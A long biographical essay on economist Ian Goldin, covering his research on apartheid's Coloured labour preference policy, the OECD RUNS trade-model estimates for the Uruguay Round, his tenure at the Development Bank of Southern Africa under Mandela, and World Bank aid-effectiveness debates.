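# Ian Goldin: from South African development economist to Oxford professor of globalisation

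## Education, exile and trade research before 1996

Ian Goldin (born in Pretoria on 3 March 1955) is a British economist of South African origin and Professor of Globalisation and Development at the University of Oxford. He ran a South African state bank under Nelson Mandela's government, served as a vice-president of the World Bank, and became the first director of what is now the Oxford Martin School, Oxford's centre for research across disciplines on global problems. His degrees and principal posts are:

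- BSc and BA, University of Cape Town; MSc, London School of Economics; DPhil (Oxford's doctorate), 1984
- 1988–1992: programme director at the Development Centre of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Paris
- until 1996: principal economist, European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), London
- 1996–2001: chief executive, Development Bank of Southern Africa (DBSA)
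- 1999: Advanced Management Program, INSEAD business school
- 2001–2003: director of development policy, World Bank
- 2003–2006: vice-president, World Bank
- 2006–2016: director, Oxford Martin School

Few sources cover the years from 1984 to 1988 or give the date after 1992 when Goldin joined the EBRD. In *New development at SA bank*, a report for the *Mail & Guardian*, Harverson (1996) credited him with experience of managing loans and appraising projects at the World Bank, well before the posts he held there from 2001. His official biography omits this earlier job, and Harverson gave no dates, so it could belong to either gap. The World Bank was a partner in Goldin's trade research in Paris, but that research involved no lending, so Harverson was probably not misdescribing it.

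Goldin left South Africa in 1978 for the London School of Economics and then Oxford. The country was under apartheid, the system of legally enforced racial separation and white rule that ended with the 1994 election. The Population Registration Act of 1950 classified everyone by race. The Group Areas Act of the same year allowed the state to force tens of thousands of families to the edges of towns, as the historian Mohamed Adhikari recounts in *Hope, Fear, Shame, Frustration* (2006).

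By his own later account, Goldin could not return to South Africa after about 1980, but his early research is hard to reconcile with that date. *The Coloured Labour Preference Policy*, a paper he finished no earlier than August 1982, drew on a project that covered more than four hundred workers, trade unionists and employers in the Western Cape, with interviews from July to December 1981. Unless colleagues did the interviews for him, he was in the country during that period. Harverson also wrote that Goldin had "visited the country often" since leaving, though some or all of those visits may date from the 1990s. The evidence fits a bar on his return that began after 1981 better than one that began in 1980.

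### Labour preference and *Making Race*

Goldin's thesis dealt with "Coloured preference policies" and the making of a political identity in the Western Cape. The apartheid state used "Coloured" as a legal category for people it classed as neither white nor African, and many South Africans still call themselves Coloured. Adhikari traces Coloured people's ancestry largely to Cape slaves, the indigenous Khoisan and other people of African and Asian descent, and partly to European settlers. They never made up more than 9 per cent of the national population in the twentieth century, but more than two-thirds of them live in the Western Cape.

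In that region the government gave whites first claim on jobs, Coloured people second and Africans last. Goldin found that within a year of taking office in 1948, the National Party had replaced 1,696 African state employees with 1,290 whites and 406 Coloured people. Under closed-shop agreements and apprenticeship rules, Coloured workers could enter trades that excluded Africans but could not compete with whites for skilled work.

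The bottom rung depended on influx control, the permit rules that decided where Africans could live and work. From 1949 an African looking for work could stay in the Cape Peninsula for only fourteen days a year. In 1955 the Secretary of Native Affairs, W. Eiselen, said the policy's aim was "the ultimate elimination of Natives from this region". Between January 1959 and March 1962 officials expelled over 18,000 men and nearly 6,000 women from the Peninsula, usually to one of the homelands, the territories that the state assigned to Black South Africans and treated as self-governing or independent.

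The government adopted this policy even though the region's employers wanted cheap labour. In a 1981 book, Marion Lacey had attributed this to mine owners, who in the 1920s wanted the Eastern Cape's workers for themselves. Goldin replied that mine labour had been a major issue before 1920, so it could not explain why the policy took shape when it did. He attributed the policy mainly to fear of joint African and Coloured opposition. The Industrial and Commercial Workers' Union was organising both groups and reached its peak in 1927–28. In the same period the prime minister, J. B. M. Hertzog, proposed to extend the vote to Coloured men and take it away from Africans.

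The timing does not fully fit Goldin's argument either, since Hertzog's government began tightening controls on Africans in 1924, some years before the union's peak. The behaviour of employers supports his argument better. The Cape Chamber of Industries accepted influx control in principle, yet in 1960 it was asking for a local pool of African labour. Farmers and manufacturers who could not move elsewhere complained most. Local businesses kept trying to soften the policy, so local profit alone does not explain it.

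By the early 1980s the policy was failing even to control labour. Officials estimated that 60,000 Africans were working illegally in Cape Town, more than the number working there legally. The policy was meant to favour Coloured workers, but Goldin calculated that over 90 per cent of Coloured earners received less than the poverty datum line, an official minimum budget. He could count only individual earners, not families, so the figure may overstate household poverty.

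Goldin also argued that the state had political aims in granting these privileges. P. W. Botha's government was then planning separate parliamentary chambers for whites, Coloured people and Indians, with none for Africans. Goldin saw the plan as a new attempt to detach Coloured people, especially their middle class, from a common black opposition. *Making race* (1987), his book on the subject, begins with the resulting constitution and interprets it as an effort to reconstitute Coloured political identity. He had earlier written *The poverty of Coloured Labour Preference* (1984), a University of Cape Town working paper on the economics and ideology of the policy.

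*Coloured Dilemmas* (1989), in the *Journal of African History*, reviewed the book together with Gavin Lewis's history of Coloured politics, *Between the Wire and the Wall*. Adhikari later raised the more searching objection that writers on the subject had treated Coloured identity either as the automatic product of racial mixing or as a label that white rulers imposed to divide and rule. He argued that both views denied Coloured people a significant part in making their own identity.

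Adhikari lists *Making Race* among the recent studies in this literature but does not single it out. The charge is only half fair as a description of Goldin's thinking. The книга's title and its stress on constitutions and labour law put the state at the centre. But Goldin had written in the earlier paper that Coloured identity "cannot simply be ascribed to the successful penetration of a dominant ideology". He allowed for family, religion and culture, and noted that the identity had been a source of strength and dignity for many working-class people.

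The two men differ more sharply over how durable the identity was. Goldin saw the election boycotts and the uprisings of 1976 as signs that people were increasingly rejecting the label and "defining themselves". Adhikari holds that the identity stayed remarkably stable throughout white rule, and that from the late 1970s rejection of it spread among the educated and politicised. Goldin's interviews leaned towards trade unionists and community leaders, which may have made the rejection look broader than it was.

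### How the RUNS model worked

Goldin moved from labour history to trade at the OECD Development Centre, which studies poorer economies. The Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the World Trade Organization, had stalled several times over agriculture, and negotiators wanted to know what a deal would be worth. To answer this, the Centre used RUNS (Rural-Urban, North-South), a general equilibrium trade model run on a computer, which estimates how a change in tariffs or subsidies alters prices, output and income across all linked markets.

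Jean-Marc Burniaux and Jean Waelbroeck developed the RUNS model in the early 1980s. *Trade Policies in a Global Context* (Burniaux and van der Mensbrugghe, 1991) sets out the specification of the updated version and describes it as part of a 1990–92 programme on developing-country agriculture that Goldin directed. Goldin did not build the model, but he co-wrote the studies that presented its results to governments.

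Brandao and Martin (1993), in *Implications of agricultural trade liberalization for the developing countries*, used the same updated model at the World Bank and described its workings. It divides the world into 22 regions and the economy into 20 products, of which 15 are farm goods. The starting data are for 1985. For each product and region the modellers enter a "wedge", the gap that tariffs, quotas and other border measures open between the domestic and the world price:

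domestic price = world price × (1 + *t*)

For Japanese wheat, *t* was 5.21, so wheat in Japan cost about 6.2 times the world price. For Chinese rice, *t* was −0.45 because the state held the price 45 per cent below the world level, which amounted to a tax on farmers. A second set of wedges records subsidies paid directly to producers.

Behavioural rules then link the markets. Buyers treat wheat from any country as the same product, but manufactures from different countries as imperfect substitutes. Workers migrate from rural to urban areas as the income gap widens. Farmers face rising costs as they bring the last available land into use. Savings limit investment, and each region's trade balance is fixed in advance.

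The modellers solve the system forward to 2002 in three-year steps, first with existing policies and then with smaller wedges. A 36 per cent cut in border protection, for instance, lowers *t* for Japanese wheat from 5.21 to about 3.33. The domestic price would fall by 30 per cent if the world price stayed the same, but Japan's additional imports change the world price, and the model calculates the resulting changes everywhere else.

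The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the reform on world prices and on each region's welfare. The change in welfare is measured in money, as the change in what households must spend to reach a given standard of satisfaction, adjusted for the taxes that governments gain or lose. A country can gain because its resources move to better uses, or because its export prices rise relative to its import prices. A food importer can gain from using its resources better but lose because its imports become more expensive relative to its exports.

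### The estimates and their critics

In *Trade Liberalisation*, a short OECD policy brief, Goldin and van der Mensbrugghe (1992) estimated that the world's trade barriers cost over $475 billion a year. They estimated that partial reform of the kind then under negotiation would bring gains of $195 billion, about 41 per cent of that cost. Over $90 billion of the gains would go to developing and formerly centrally planned countries, though the European Community, Japan and the smaller European Free Trade Association would gain most.

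How solid was the $90 billion? Brandao and Martin ran RUNS with cuts to farm protection alone, based on the compromise text that Arthur Dunkel, then head of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), had tabled in 1991. They tried four versions, with these annual gains in billions of dollars:

| Who reforms | Developing countries | Sub-Saharan Africa, excluding Nigeria and South Africa | OECD countries | World |
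|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries only | 0.6 | −0.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| All, on Dunkel's terms | 19.8 | −0.2 | 63.3 | 88.9 |
| All, including cuts in taxes on farmers | 59.2 | −0.1 | 73.4 | 139.1 |
| Developing countries only | 56.5 | 0.2 | −18.2 | 36.8 |

Almost all of the possible gain to developing countries came from changing their own policies. Much of it depended on some of them, above all China, reducing taxes on their own farmers, which Dunkel's text did not require. Under the terms actually proposed, the gain was about $20 billion.

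Brandao and Martin attributed the gap between their $59 billion and the 1992 brief's $90 billion to the deeper subsidy cuts that Goldin and van der Mensbrugghe had assumed. The brief had also covered trade in general, and its $90 billion included the former communist economies, which Brandao and Martin counted separately. When they let farm productivity respond to prices, the $20 billion rose to $44 billion.

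In 1993 Goldin, Knudsen and van der Mensbrugghe published the full study as a book, *Trade Liberalisation: Global Economic Implications*. Two later surveys for the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) give different main figures for it. Francois (2000), in *Assessing the Results of General Equilibrium Studies of Multilateral Trade Negotiations*, names it as the basis for the OECD's widely quoted estimate of $200 billion a year. Whalley (2000), in *What Can the Developing Countries Infer from the Uruguay Round Models*, gives $511 billion. The lower figure is much more likely to be the estimate for the deal under negotiation, because it is close to the $195 billion in the previous year's brief and a press report that Whalley reproduces mentions earlier studies with a $200 billion gain. His $511 billion may be an estimate for removing all barriers, which the brief had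 put at over $475 billion.

Francois objects to how such numbers were presented to the public. He writes that the studies gave broad ranges, that all of them omitted important parts of the negotiations, and that they were preliminary, since they relied on guesses about an agreement that did not yet exist. Economists failed to communicate those limits, institutions added their own spin, and the public came to believe that "a big cheque was in the mail" for every member country. His criticism also covered his own work, since he had co-written the GATT study behind the other famous figure, $500 billion.

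In the closing stages, Peter Sutherland, Dunkel's successor, pressed that GATT figure on governments, not the OECD's. Whalley considers it central to persuading them to finish the Round. He also thinks Sutherland's use of it was defensible, because nobody yet knew how modest the final cuts would be. The OECD figure, from Goldin's programme, was one of the two best-known numbers in the debate, but there is stronger evidence that the GATT figure influenced the outcome.

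Brandao and Martin, who worked with RUNS, had warned that models of this kind treated farm protection crudely. Some American programmes paid farmers to leave land idle, so ending them could raise output and lower world prices, the reverse of the usual prediction. Brandao and Martin tested a 20 per cent cut in the requirements to idle land, and it barely changed the results. They also left out Dunkel's limit on the volume of subsidised exports.

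A larger difficulty was that 15 of the 20 products in RUNS were agricultural, which left most of industry in a single category, "other manufactures". Francois points out that the model therefore could not assess the end of textile quotas, a major part of the Round, and that it understated the effect of industrial tariff cuts. About 85 per cent of the worldwide gains in RUNS studies came from agriculture, compared with less than 10 per cent in some other models. Whalley reports that agriculture accounted for some 63 per cent of the gains in another World Bank team's model, and that the share rose to 87 per cent when the team rebuilt the model along RUNS lines. So a good part of the case for agriculture as the main source of gains came from how the modellers had divided up the economy.

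Later work by Goldin's team changed the estimated distribution of gains more clearly than the total. Whalley gives the total in the 1995 version as $235 billion a year, of which $56.5 billion, or 24 per cent, went to developing countries. In the 1992 brief, developing and formerly centrally planned countries together had received about 46 per cent. The 1996 version, by Goldin and van der Mensbrugghe, showed small losses across Africa, including 0.4 per cent of national income for South Africa. Francois considers this a strength, because models that grouped Africa into larger regions had hidden the harm that higher food prices would do to importing countries.

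Nobody can check the totals against what happened, because national accounts do not measure welfare in this sense and, as Whalley notes, too much else happened to the world economy after 1994 to isolate the Round's effect. He still preferred the models to pure conjecture, provided their builders reconciled their results.

### Sustainable development and the EBRD

Goldin's programmes in Paris also covered the environment. In 1995 he and L. Alan Winters published *The Economics of Sustainable Development*. Winters also co-edited the World Bank volume that included the 1996 RUNS results.

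By then Goldin had moved to London to work at the EBRD, which governments had set up in 1991 to help former communist countries build market economies. Harverson described his job there as handling the major operational and policy questions in financing infrastructure across Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. This work was much closer to banking than his trade modelling had been. The DBSA was looking for someone with banking experience and a sound background in development, and it named him chief executive in early 1996.

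## Running the Development Bank of Southern Africa and advising Mandela, 1996 to 2001

The bank that hired Goldin grew out of apartheid planning. *The BIG four-oh*, by the bank's present chief economist (Nhleko, 2023), traces the idea to a November 1979 speech by P. W. Botha, then prime minister. Botha warned business leaders of a Marxist threat to a "constellation" of southern African states, in which he included the supposedly independent homelands. He proposed a development bank to finance infrastructure and supply expertise. South Africa and four homelands (Transkei, Bophuthatswana, Venda and Ciskei) founded the bank by treaty in 1983.

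For its first decade the DBSA paid for roads, dams, industrial parks and teacher-training colleges, many of them in the homelands. The homeland projects could help residents, but they also supported governments whose purpose was to keep Black South Africans out of national politics. Mandla Gantsho, who managed the bank's finances in 1996, told Radebe that the bank had tried to be "all things to all people" to advance apartheid policy (*Development Bank treads a new path*, 1996). By 1989 it had 682 staff and many layers of senior management, headed by a council of homeland and government officials.

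Several staff members revolted against the bank's white management in 1994, the year Nelson Mandela's government took office. Goldin later told members of parliament that the new government had to decide whether to "kill the beast or transform it". The government kept the bank because it had money and staff skilled in appraising projects and managing finance, according to the minutes in the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Development Bank of Southern Africa* (1999).

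The finance ministry's transformation committee began work in December 1994 and reported in May 1995. It advised the government to make the bank a government subsidiary and limit its work to infrastructure, and suggested renaming it the Infrastructure Development Bank. Other state lenders would take over farming, housing and small business. State subsidies had already stopped in 1994. So by the time Goldin applied for the job, the government had settled what the bank would finance and that it would have to cover its own costs.

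### A white chief executive

Many people at the bank had expected a Black chief executive to lead its transformation, and Goldin is white. Some staff asked Harverson why the bank could not find a capable Black South African when Black people were running ministries, and whether it had searched hard enough. The chairman, Wiseman Nkuhlu, replied that it had advertised at home and abroad, hired two recruitment agencies and invited staff to nominate candidates. Nkuhlu also chaired the Black Management Forum, which promotes Black managers. He said he was committed to that cause, but that it would be "equally unfair" to rule out white people for executive posts.

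Nkuhlu promised a mentoring programme, so that in five years the bank could choose its next chief executive from four or five candidates. The opposition was shallow. Fazal Saib, who chaired the affirmative action committee, thought most staff were relieved to have someone in charge, and Monde Zimema, one of the rebels of 1994, wanted Goldin to have a chance to prove himself.

Almost exactly on schedule, Gantsho, a Black accountant, joined the board on 1 February 2001 and succeeded Goldin, who was leaving for the World Bank. Gantsho had been on the bank's staff since October 1995 and already held a senior post when Goldin arrived, so he might have reached the top without any programme.

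June 1996 is the best date for Goldin's start at the bank, though sources disagree. Radebe, writing that August after Goldin had arrived, reported that the previous chief executive resigned in February and two managers ran the bank until June. Harverson had expected Goldin in April, but that was a forecast made in February. A biography published by the International Growth Centre, an economic research organisation, has him running the bank from 1995, which cannot be right because Harverson described him in February 1996 as newly appointed and still working for the EBRD in London.

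### Fewer managers and a new law

Goldin inherited what he called "considerable unhappiness" about a few people making all the decisions. By August 1996 several senior managers were negotiating severance pay. In November 1999 he told the finance committee of the National Council of Provinces, parliament's upper house, that the number of managers at the bank had fallen from 65 in 1994 to 25.

That count begins two years before he arrived, so he cannot take credit for the whole reduction, though the severance talks suggest that a good part of it happened under him. The cuts fell more heavily on managers, whose numbers dropped by over 60 per cent, while total staff fell by about a quarter, from 571 in 1994 to an average of 430 in 2000/01.

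Management also became more representative, though the change came early. The DBSA's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) shows that employment equity appointees, South Africa's term for people hired under affirmative action, held 77 per cent of managerial posts in March 1998 and 72 per cent three years later.

The legal reform was harder. The new constitution had abolished the homelands, which made up most of the bank's founding shareholders, and this left the bank's legal status in doubt. In February 1997 Goldin and Maria Ramos, the director-general of finance, asked parliament's finance committee to approve a bill that would turn the bank into a company. Goldin argued that the bill would also help the bank keep its AAA credit rating. About 75 per cent of the bank's funding came from the financial markets, and the government was withdrawing the guarantees that had reassured lenders.

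The committee refused. Loxton (1997) reported in *No stamp for bank Bill* that some organisations that members had faxed replied that nobody had consulted them on the final draft, or that the bank would gain an unfair advantage or intrude on their business. Opposition members asked why the bank would be exempt from the controls on ordinary banks, and others feared "privatisation by stealth". Ramos answered that it would lend only for infrastructure that others found too risky and would remain under parliament's control.

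Parliament passed a revised version two months later, with changes that matched the complaints. The *Development Bank of Southern Africa Bill* (1997) had treated the bank as a company under the Companies Act and exempted it from all banking law. The *Development Bank of Southern Africa Act, 1997* dropped both provisions. It also restricted the bank to wholesale funding, which meant working through councils, utilities and other institutions instead of dealing with the public.

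The bank's share capital also changed. Goldin had told the committee that the government would hold R2 billion of a R5 billion share capital, and the bill gave it 200,000 shares of R10,000 each. But the government had paid in only R200 million. The final Act cut the number of shares to 20,000, which matches that sum, and obliged shareholders to pay the other R4.8 billion if the board asked for it. This gave lenders to the bank the security of a large reserve. Goldin and Ramos got the legal basis they wanted, but the committee and rival lenders had probably helped to shape its terms.

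The Act does not mention infrastructure. The DBSA's *Governance* attributes the bank's focus on it to regulations under the Act. Regulations also set the countries where the bank could lend, which came to include all members of SADC, the regional bloc. The DBSA's *Annual Report 2003/04* (2004) dates this wider mandate to 1996. The bank had already put R72 million into starting the Lesotho Highlands water scheme, so lending abroad was not entirely new.

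### Growth and profit

Mandela (1997), in *Mandela Address at DBSA*, praised the bank for raising its disbursements, the money it paid out to projects, "from R1bn in 1995 to over R3 billion this year". He spoke in Johannesburg on 21 November 1997, when the financial year still had four months to run. The accounts later confirmed this, showing R3.3 billion for the year to March 1998. Some of the growth came before Goldin, since Radebe had reported a record R1.3 billion in 1996, but the rise from there to R3.3 billion came under him.

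It was also the peak. The bank's later accounts give these figures, in millions of rand:

| Year to 31 March | New lending approved | Disbursed | Operating costs | Surplus | Return on average assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4,338 | 3,301 | 160 | 177 | 1.8% |
| 1999 | 1,903 | 2,457 | 169 | 615 | 4.5% |
| 2000 | 2,040 | 1,702 | 181 | 414 | 2.6% |
| 2001 | 2,217 | 1,622 | 232 | 632 | 3.7% |

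By Goldin's last year the bank was paying out half as much as at its peak, while its operating costs had risen by 45 per cent. He was not necessarily to blame, since the government was reorganising the local councils that had become the bank's main clients. Gantsho's first reports link the later recovery in domestic lending partly to progress in that reorganisation. Disbursements reached R3.7 billion in 2002/03.

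In November 1999 Goldin gave the committee better news about the balance sheet. Total assets had risen from R12.0 billion to R15.6 billion in the year to March 1999, and the surplus from R177 million to R509 million. The return on assets follows from those figures:

average assets = (R12.0 billion + R15.6 billion) ÷ 2 = R13.8 billion

return on assets = R509 million ÷ R13.8 billion = 3.7 per cent

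The bank later restated that year's surplus as R615 million, which lifts the return to 4.5 per cent, so Goldin did not overstate it. But he was comparing it with a poor year, 1997/98, when the bank earned R177 million. Nhleko puts net earnings at R255 million in 1994, when the bank had less than half the assets.

When a committee member asked how the bank had grown so fast without subsidies, its delegation credited internal restructuring. That explained at most part of the growth, because the government had decided to channel its lending to councils through the DBSA. The Parliament of South Africa's *Local Authorities Loans Fund Acts Repeal Bill* (1997) provided for the bank to take over the assets and debts of an older state fund, which had lent mainly to formerly white councils at fairly low risk.

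This transfer may have inflated the 1999 results. The bank's development loans and investments rose by R2.7 billion that year. New lending cannot account for the whole rise, because the bank disbursed only R2.5 billion while borrowers were repaying old loans. Foreign-currency loans that gained value in rand could explain some of the gap, and the fund's old loans could explain more.

Goldin also told the committee that the bank had written off nothing in the previous year. However, the money it set aside for losses rose from 6.3 per cent of its development loans in March 1999 to 7.3 per cent a year later.

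The delegation said the bank's projects had created 38,000 jobs in the previous year. This was the bank's own estimate and probably included jobs paid for by other investors. For 1994 to 2004, the bank published a total of 527,874 jobs from projects approved with its co-funders, but Gantsho attributed only about 92,000 to the bank's own spending.

### Who got the loans

Goldin conceded to the same committee that the bank had neglected rural development, and asked members how it could do better. The Northern Province (now Limpopo), one of the country's poorest, had received 6 per cent of the year's commitments. Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, had received 14 per cent, as had KwaZulu-Natal. He explained that the bank lent where people were willing to start a project and able to repay, and that its lending did not reflect need.

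One member complained that power lines from Pretoria to Mozambique crossed the Northern Province while people there had no electricity, and asked why the bank seemed so happy to secure projects abroad. The delegation answered that foreign lending had not left South African projects short of money. It added that the bank had persuaded Eskom, the state electricity company, not to connect communities that still lacked water, because water was more urgent.

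At that point 16 per cent of commitments went to SADC and multi-country projects and 4 per cent elsewhere in Africa, within a limit of one-third of total loans. In 2000/01, Goldin's last year, foreign borrowers received 56 per cent of new approvals. Weak demand in South Africa explains this better than a preference for foreign projects. South African approvals fell to R971 million that year but recovered to R2.6 billion the next year, about four-fifths of the total.

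The bank neglected poor areas largely because of the terms on which the government had kept it. Without subsidies or guarantees, it had to borrow in the markets. It needed its AAA rating to borrow cheaply, and keeping that rating required clients who would repay. It also had to charge clients for the risk of default, which the state had previously carried. A council whose residents could not pay their water bills was therefore less likely to get a loan and likely to pay more for one.

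Goldin had some room to act within those terms. He told the committee of a plan to use money that might have been paid as dividends for grants and cheap loans to strengthen weak councils. In 2001/02 Gantsho launched a DBSA Development Fund with R80 million for much the same purpose. By 2005 he had also introduced cheaper loans for poorer municipalities. He told the *Mail & Guardian*, for *A quiet revolution* (2005), that he wanted to challenge the assumption that poorer borrowers should pay more.

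Gantsho did this under the same Act, so the law had not forced the bank to lend as it did in the 1990s. But the bank could bear the risk more easily under him because it had more capital and reserves. These had grown from R6.1 billion in 1998 to R8.3 billion in 2001, mostly under Goldin, and they passed R11 billion in 2004. The pattern of lending also did not change immediately. In 2001/02, the Northern Province and three other provinces together received only 8 per cent of approvals within South Africa.

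The International Growth Centre's biography is more generous about these years. It says the bank under Goldin financed services in over 500 municipalities, which is possible, since the bank had more than 600 clients of all kinds. It also says the bank supported "agriculture and small business initiatives throughout Africa", but before Goldin arrived the government had told the bank to leave farming and small business, and SADC covers only the south of the continent.

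### What "adviser to Mandela" meant

Goldin's official biography also describes him as an adviser to Mandela. The International Growth Centre's version, which dates from his early years as a director at Oxford, does not. Goldin also did not use the word "adviser" in *President Nelson Mandela*, the tribute he wrote when Mandela died (Goldin, 2013). In it, he recalled that they first met in Paris, soon after Mandela's release from prison, and that he was later invited to join the government as head of the bank. He described being "intimately involved in discussions on economic policy", accompanying Mandela on state visits to France, Britain and other countries, and taking the financial lead on South Africa's Olympic bid.

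His post makes this kind of access plausible. Trevor Manuel, the finance minister, was also the bank's governor and represented the government as its owner, and Ramos joined its board in August 1997. Goldin therefore dealt regularly with the people who ran economic policy, without needing a separate appointment. A formal post as presidential adviser seems unlikely, since Mandela addressed him in the 1997 speech as "Dr. Goldin", alongside the bank's directors and staff, and he appears in the 1999 minutes as chief executive and managing director.

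Goldin's influence on policy is harder to judge. He recalled that Mandela once questioned him closely about savings and interest rates, and that Mandela repeated the arguments to a journalist years later. This suggests that Mandela remembered the advice, but the account is Goldin's own. The praise from Mandela and Manuel concerns the bank. Mandela commended its "work in policy development", and Manuel (2000), in *Press Statement by the Honourable Trevor Manuel, Minister of Finance*, credited it with becoming a key agent in infrastructure and development finance over five years, a period that began before Goldin arrived.

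The dates also limit what Goldin could have shaped. Nkuhlu was already referring to the government's new macroeconomic plan by August 1996, about two months after Goldin started. Mandela left office in 1999, so Goldin served under him for only three of his nearly five years at the bank.

On 5 June 1996 South Africa's Cabinet backed Cape Town's bid for the 2004 Olympics, partly because of an analysis by the DBSA. The *Cabinet Agreement on the Cape Town 2004 Olympic Bid* repeats the bank's main forecasts, that the Games would add over R30 billion to the economy between 1997 and 2006, create more than 90,000 permanent jobs, and raise enough extra tax revenue to cover the public cost. Staging the Games would require about R7.5 billion of capital spending, roughly half of it private.

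Goldin took over only that month, so the bank's staff must have done most of this work before he arrived, unless he contributed from London. His own financial role more likely came during the fifteen months of campaigning that followed.

In June 1997, a team appointed to assess the Olympic bid's effects called the bank's forecasts over-optimistic, the *Mail & Guardian* reported in *Cold water on Olympic bid* (1997). John Stuart, the University of Cape Town economist who wrote the team's report, argued that the bank had understated the limits on investment, output, jobs and construction capacity, and that it should have given more weight to inflation. When builders are already busy, extra spending pushes up prices instead of creating work. By then the bank's figures had helped to win over the Cabinet, and the bid team was using them prominently in its proposals to the International Olympic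 Committee.

The committee chose Athens that September. Cape Town received only 16 votes in the first round, and most of the African members had not supported it. Several of them told the *Mail & Guardian* (*Why Africa turned its back on us*, 1997) that using Mandela as a trump card had failed, and that they would back a later bid with new personnel and a different approach.

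## The World Bank and the Oxford Martin School, 2001 to 2016

The World Bank lends money and gives advice to developing countries. Goldin joined it in January 2001 as director of development policy, according to the International Growth Centre's profile of him. He worked under Nicholas Stern, the bank's chief economist, who ran its research department. The profile credits Goldin with a "catalytic role" in the bank's research on trade, infrastructure and migration. His official biography, the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Ian Goldin*, calls his part in the research and strategy agenda "pivotal", but neither source names a study.

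Goldin certainly directed *The Role and Effectiveness of Development Assistance* (Rogers, 2002), a paper that the bank presented in March 2002 at a United Nations conference on development finance in Monterrey, Mexico. Rogers was the lead author and worked under Stern and Goldin. The many people who contributed or commented included Amartya Sen, Angus Deaton and Maria Ramos, who had taken the DBSA bill to parliament with Goldin five years earlier.

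The bank reprinted the paper that year in the collection *A case for aid* (Wolfensohn, Stern and colleagues, 2002), after a speech by the bank's president, James Wolfensohn, and a note by Stern. The contents page lists the paper's authors alphabetically as Goldin, Rogers and Stern, so Goldin's first place does not show that he wrote most of it.

### The argument for more aid

Rogers conceded that much past aid had failed. During the Cold War, donors sent large sums to Zaire under President Mobutu because they wanted a buffer against communism, and officials took much of the money for themselves. Donors had also believed, wrongly, that conditions attached to loans could make up for a government's lack of interest in reform.

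He gave two reasons why a country's policies matter so much to aid. First, inflation or corruption can ruin a well-designed project. Second, aid money is fungible, meaning that it can free up a government's own money for other uses. If a donor pays for primary schools that the government was going to build anyway, the government can spend what it saves on the army. The aid has then in effect paid for the army, even though the donor sees a successful school project.

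Rogers argued that donors had become better at choosing which countries to aid. In 1990, countries with worse policies received $44 of aid per person and those with better policies $39. By the late 1990s the figures were about $16 and $28. Aid per person had fallen in both groups, but by less in the countries with better policies. Over the decade, aid fell from 0.33 per cent of donor countries' national income to 0.22 per cent, and Rogers complained that rich countries had cut it just as it was starting to work.

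His main evidence was an estimate of how many people an extra $1 billion would lift permanently above the poverty line of $1 a day. If donors divided the money among countries in the same proportions as existing aid, the estimate was 105,000 people for 1990, or about $9,500 each, and 284,000 for 1997–98, or about $3,500 each. The estimate rose to 434,000 if the money was divided like that of the International Development Association (IDA), the bank's fund for the poorest countries.

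### How the estimate worked

The method came from *Aid Allocation and Poverty Reduction*, by Collier and Dollar, two economists at the bank. They first estimated how aid and policy together affect growth, using the bank's ratings of 20 aspects of each country's policies. They then used those estimates to calculate the effect on poverty.

Beynon (2003), in *Poverty Efficient Aid Allocations*, summarises the first step. Extra aid worth 1 per cent of a country's GDP raises its growth rate by about 0.6 percentage points if its policies are good, 0.4 if they are average and 0.2 if they are poor. The gain shrinks as a country receives more aid. For the second step, the calculation needs an assumption about how far poverty falls when the economy grows:

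people lifted out of poverty = number of poor people × extra growth × fall in poverty for each 1 per cent of growth

A hypothetical country with average policies has a GDP of $50 billion and 25 million poor people. Extra aid of $500 million is 1 per cent of GDP, so growth rises by 0.4 percentage points. If each 1 per cent of growth cuts the number of poor people by 2 per cent, the aid reduces it by 0.8 per cent, or 200,000 people. At that rate, $1 billion would lift 400,000 people out of poverty, or half as many if the country's policies were poor. The worldwide figure is an average of such results, weighted by each country's share of aid.

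The worldwide figure can therefore rise even if donors do not choose countries any better. It rises when the bank gives countries higher policy scores or when total aid falls, because an extra dollar does more good where there is less aid. Beynon separated these effects and found that almost none of the improvement in the 1990s came from changes in how donors divided aid among countries. Falling aid volumes could account for all of IDA's improvement and much of the improvement in aid as a whole. The bank had also rescaled its policy scores in 1998, which may have inflated the rest.

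This undermines Rogers's use of the figures. He attributed the near-tripling to better targeting and regretted that aid had fallen at the same time, but the fall itself produced much of the near-tripling. Beynon still thought the case for more aid was strong, based on other evidence, including evaluations of individual projects.

### The dispute over the regressions

William Easterly, who had himself worked at the World Bank, made a more basic objection. The best-known evidence that aid works in well-run countries was a paper that Craig Burnside and David Dollar published in 2000. They used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with several others:

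growth = other factors + *a* × aid + *b* × (aid × policy)

If *b* is positive, aid adds more to growth where policy is better. Burnside and Dollar found that it was. Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003), in *New Data, New Doubts*, kept the same equation, rebuilt the data from the original sources and added countries and years. Their main results, with outliers left out, were:

| Data | Countries | Years | Observations | *b* | Statistically significant? |
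|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnside and Dollar's | Original | 1970–93 | 270 | 0.19 | Yes |
| New | Original | 1970–93 | 268 | 0.34 | Yes |
| New | Original | 1970–97 | 310 | 0.30 | Narrowly not |
| New | All available | 1970–93 | 291 | −0.08 | No |
| New | All available | 1970–97 | 345 | −0.15 | No |

Easterly and colleagues concluded only that economists should be less confident that aid raises growth in well-run countries, not that aid was useless. In *Can Foreign Aid Buy Growth?*, Easterly added that, even on the original data, the original result disappeared when he used the standard OECD measure of aid, other measures of good policy, or averages over 12 or 24 years instead of four.

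In *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, Burnside and Dollar (2004) replied that the result had changed because of the eight added countries, not the added years, and the table supports this. Three of the eight accounted for much of the change. Jordan and Papua New Guinea had grown surprisingly slowly despite good policies and plenty of aid, while Uganda had grown fast from 1986 to 1993, when its policy score was low. Uganda is a difficult case for both sides because Rogers had used it as a model of aid helping a government to reform. The regression cannot detect that kind of success, since it treats policy as given.

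Burnside and Dollar also sorted the new data into nine groups by levels of aid and policy. Countries high on both grew fastest, 1.21 percentage points a year more than other factors could explain. But among countries with good policies, the growth advantage of high aid over lower aid was not statistically significant. In their reply, Burnside and Dollar made a good case that policy matters for growth but a much weaker one that aid does, for which they turned to theory and case studies.

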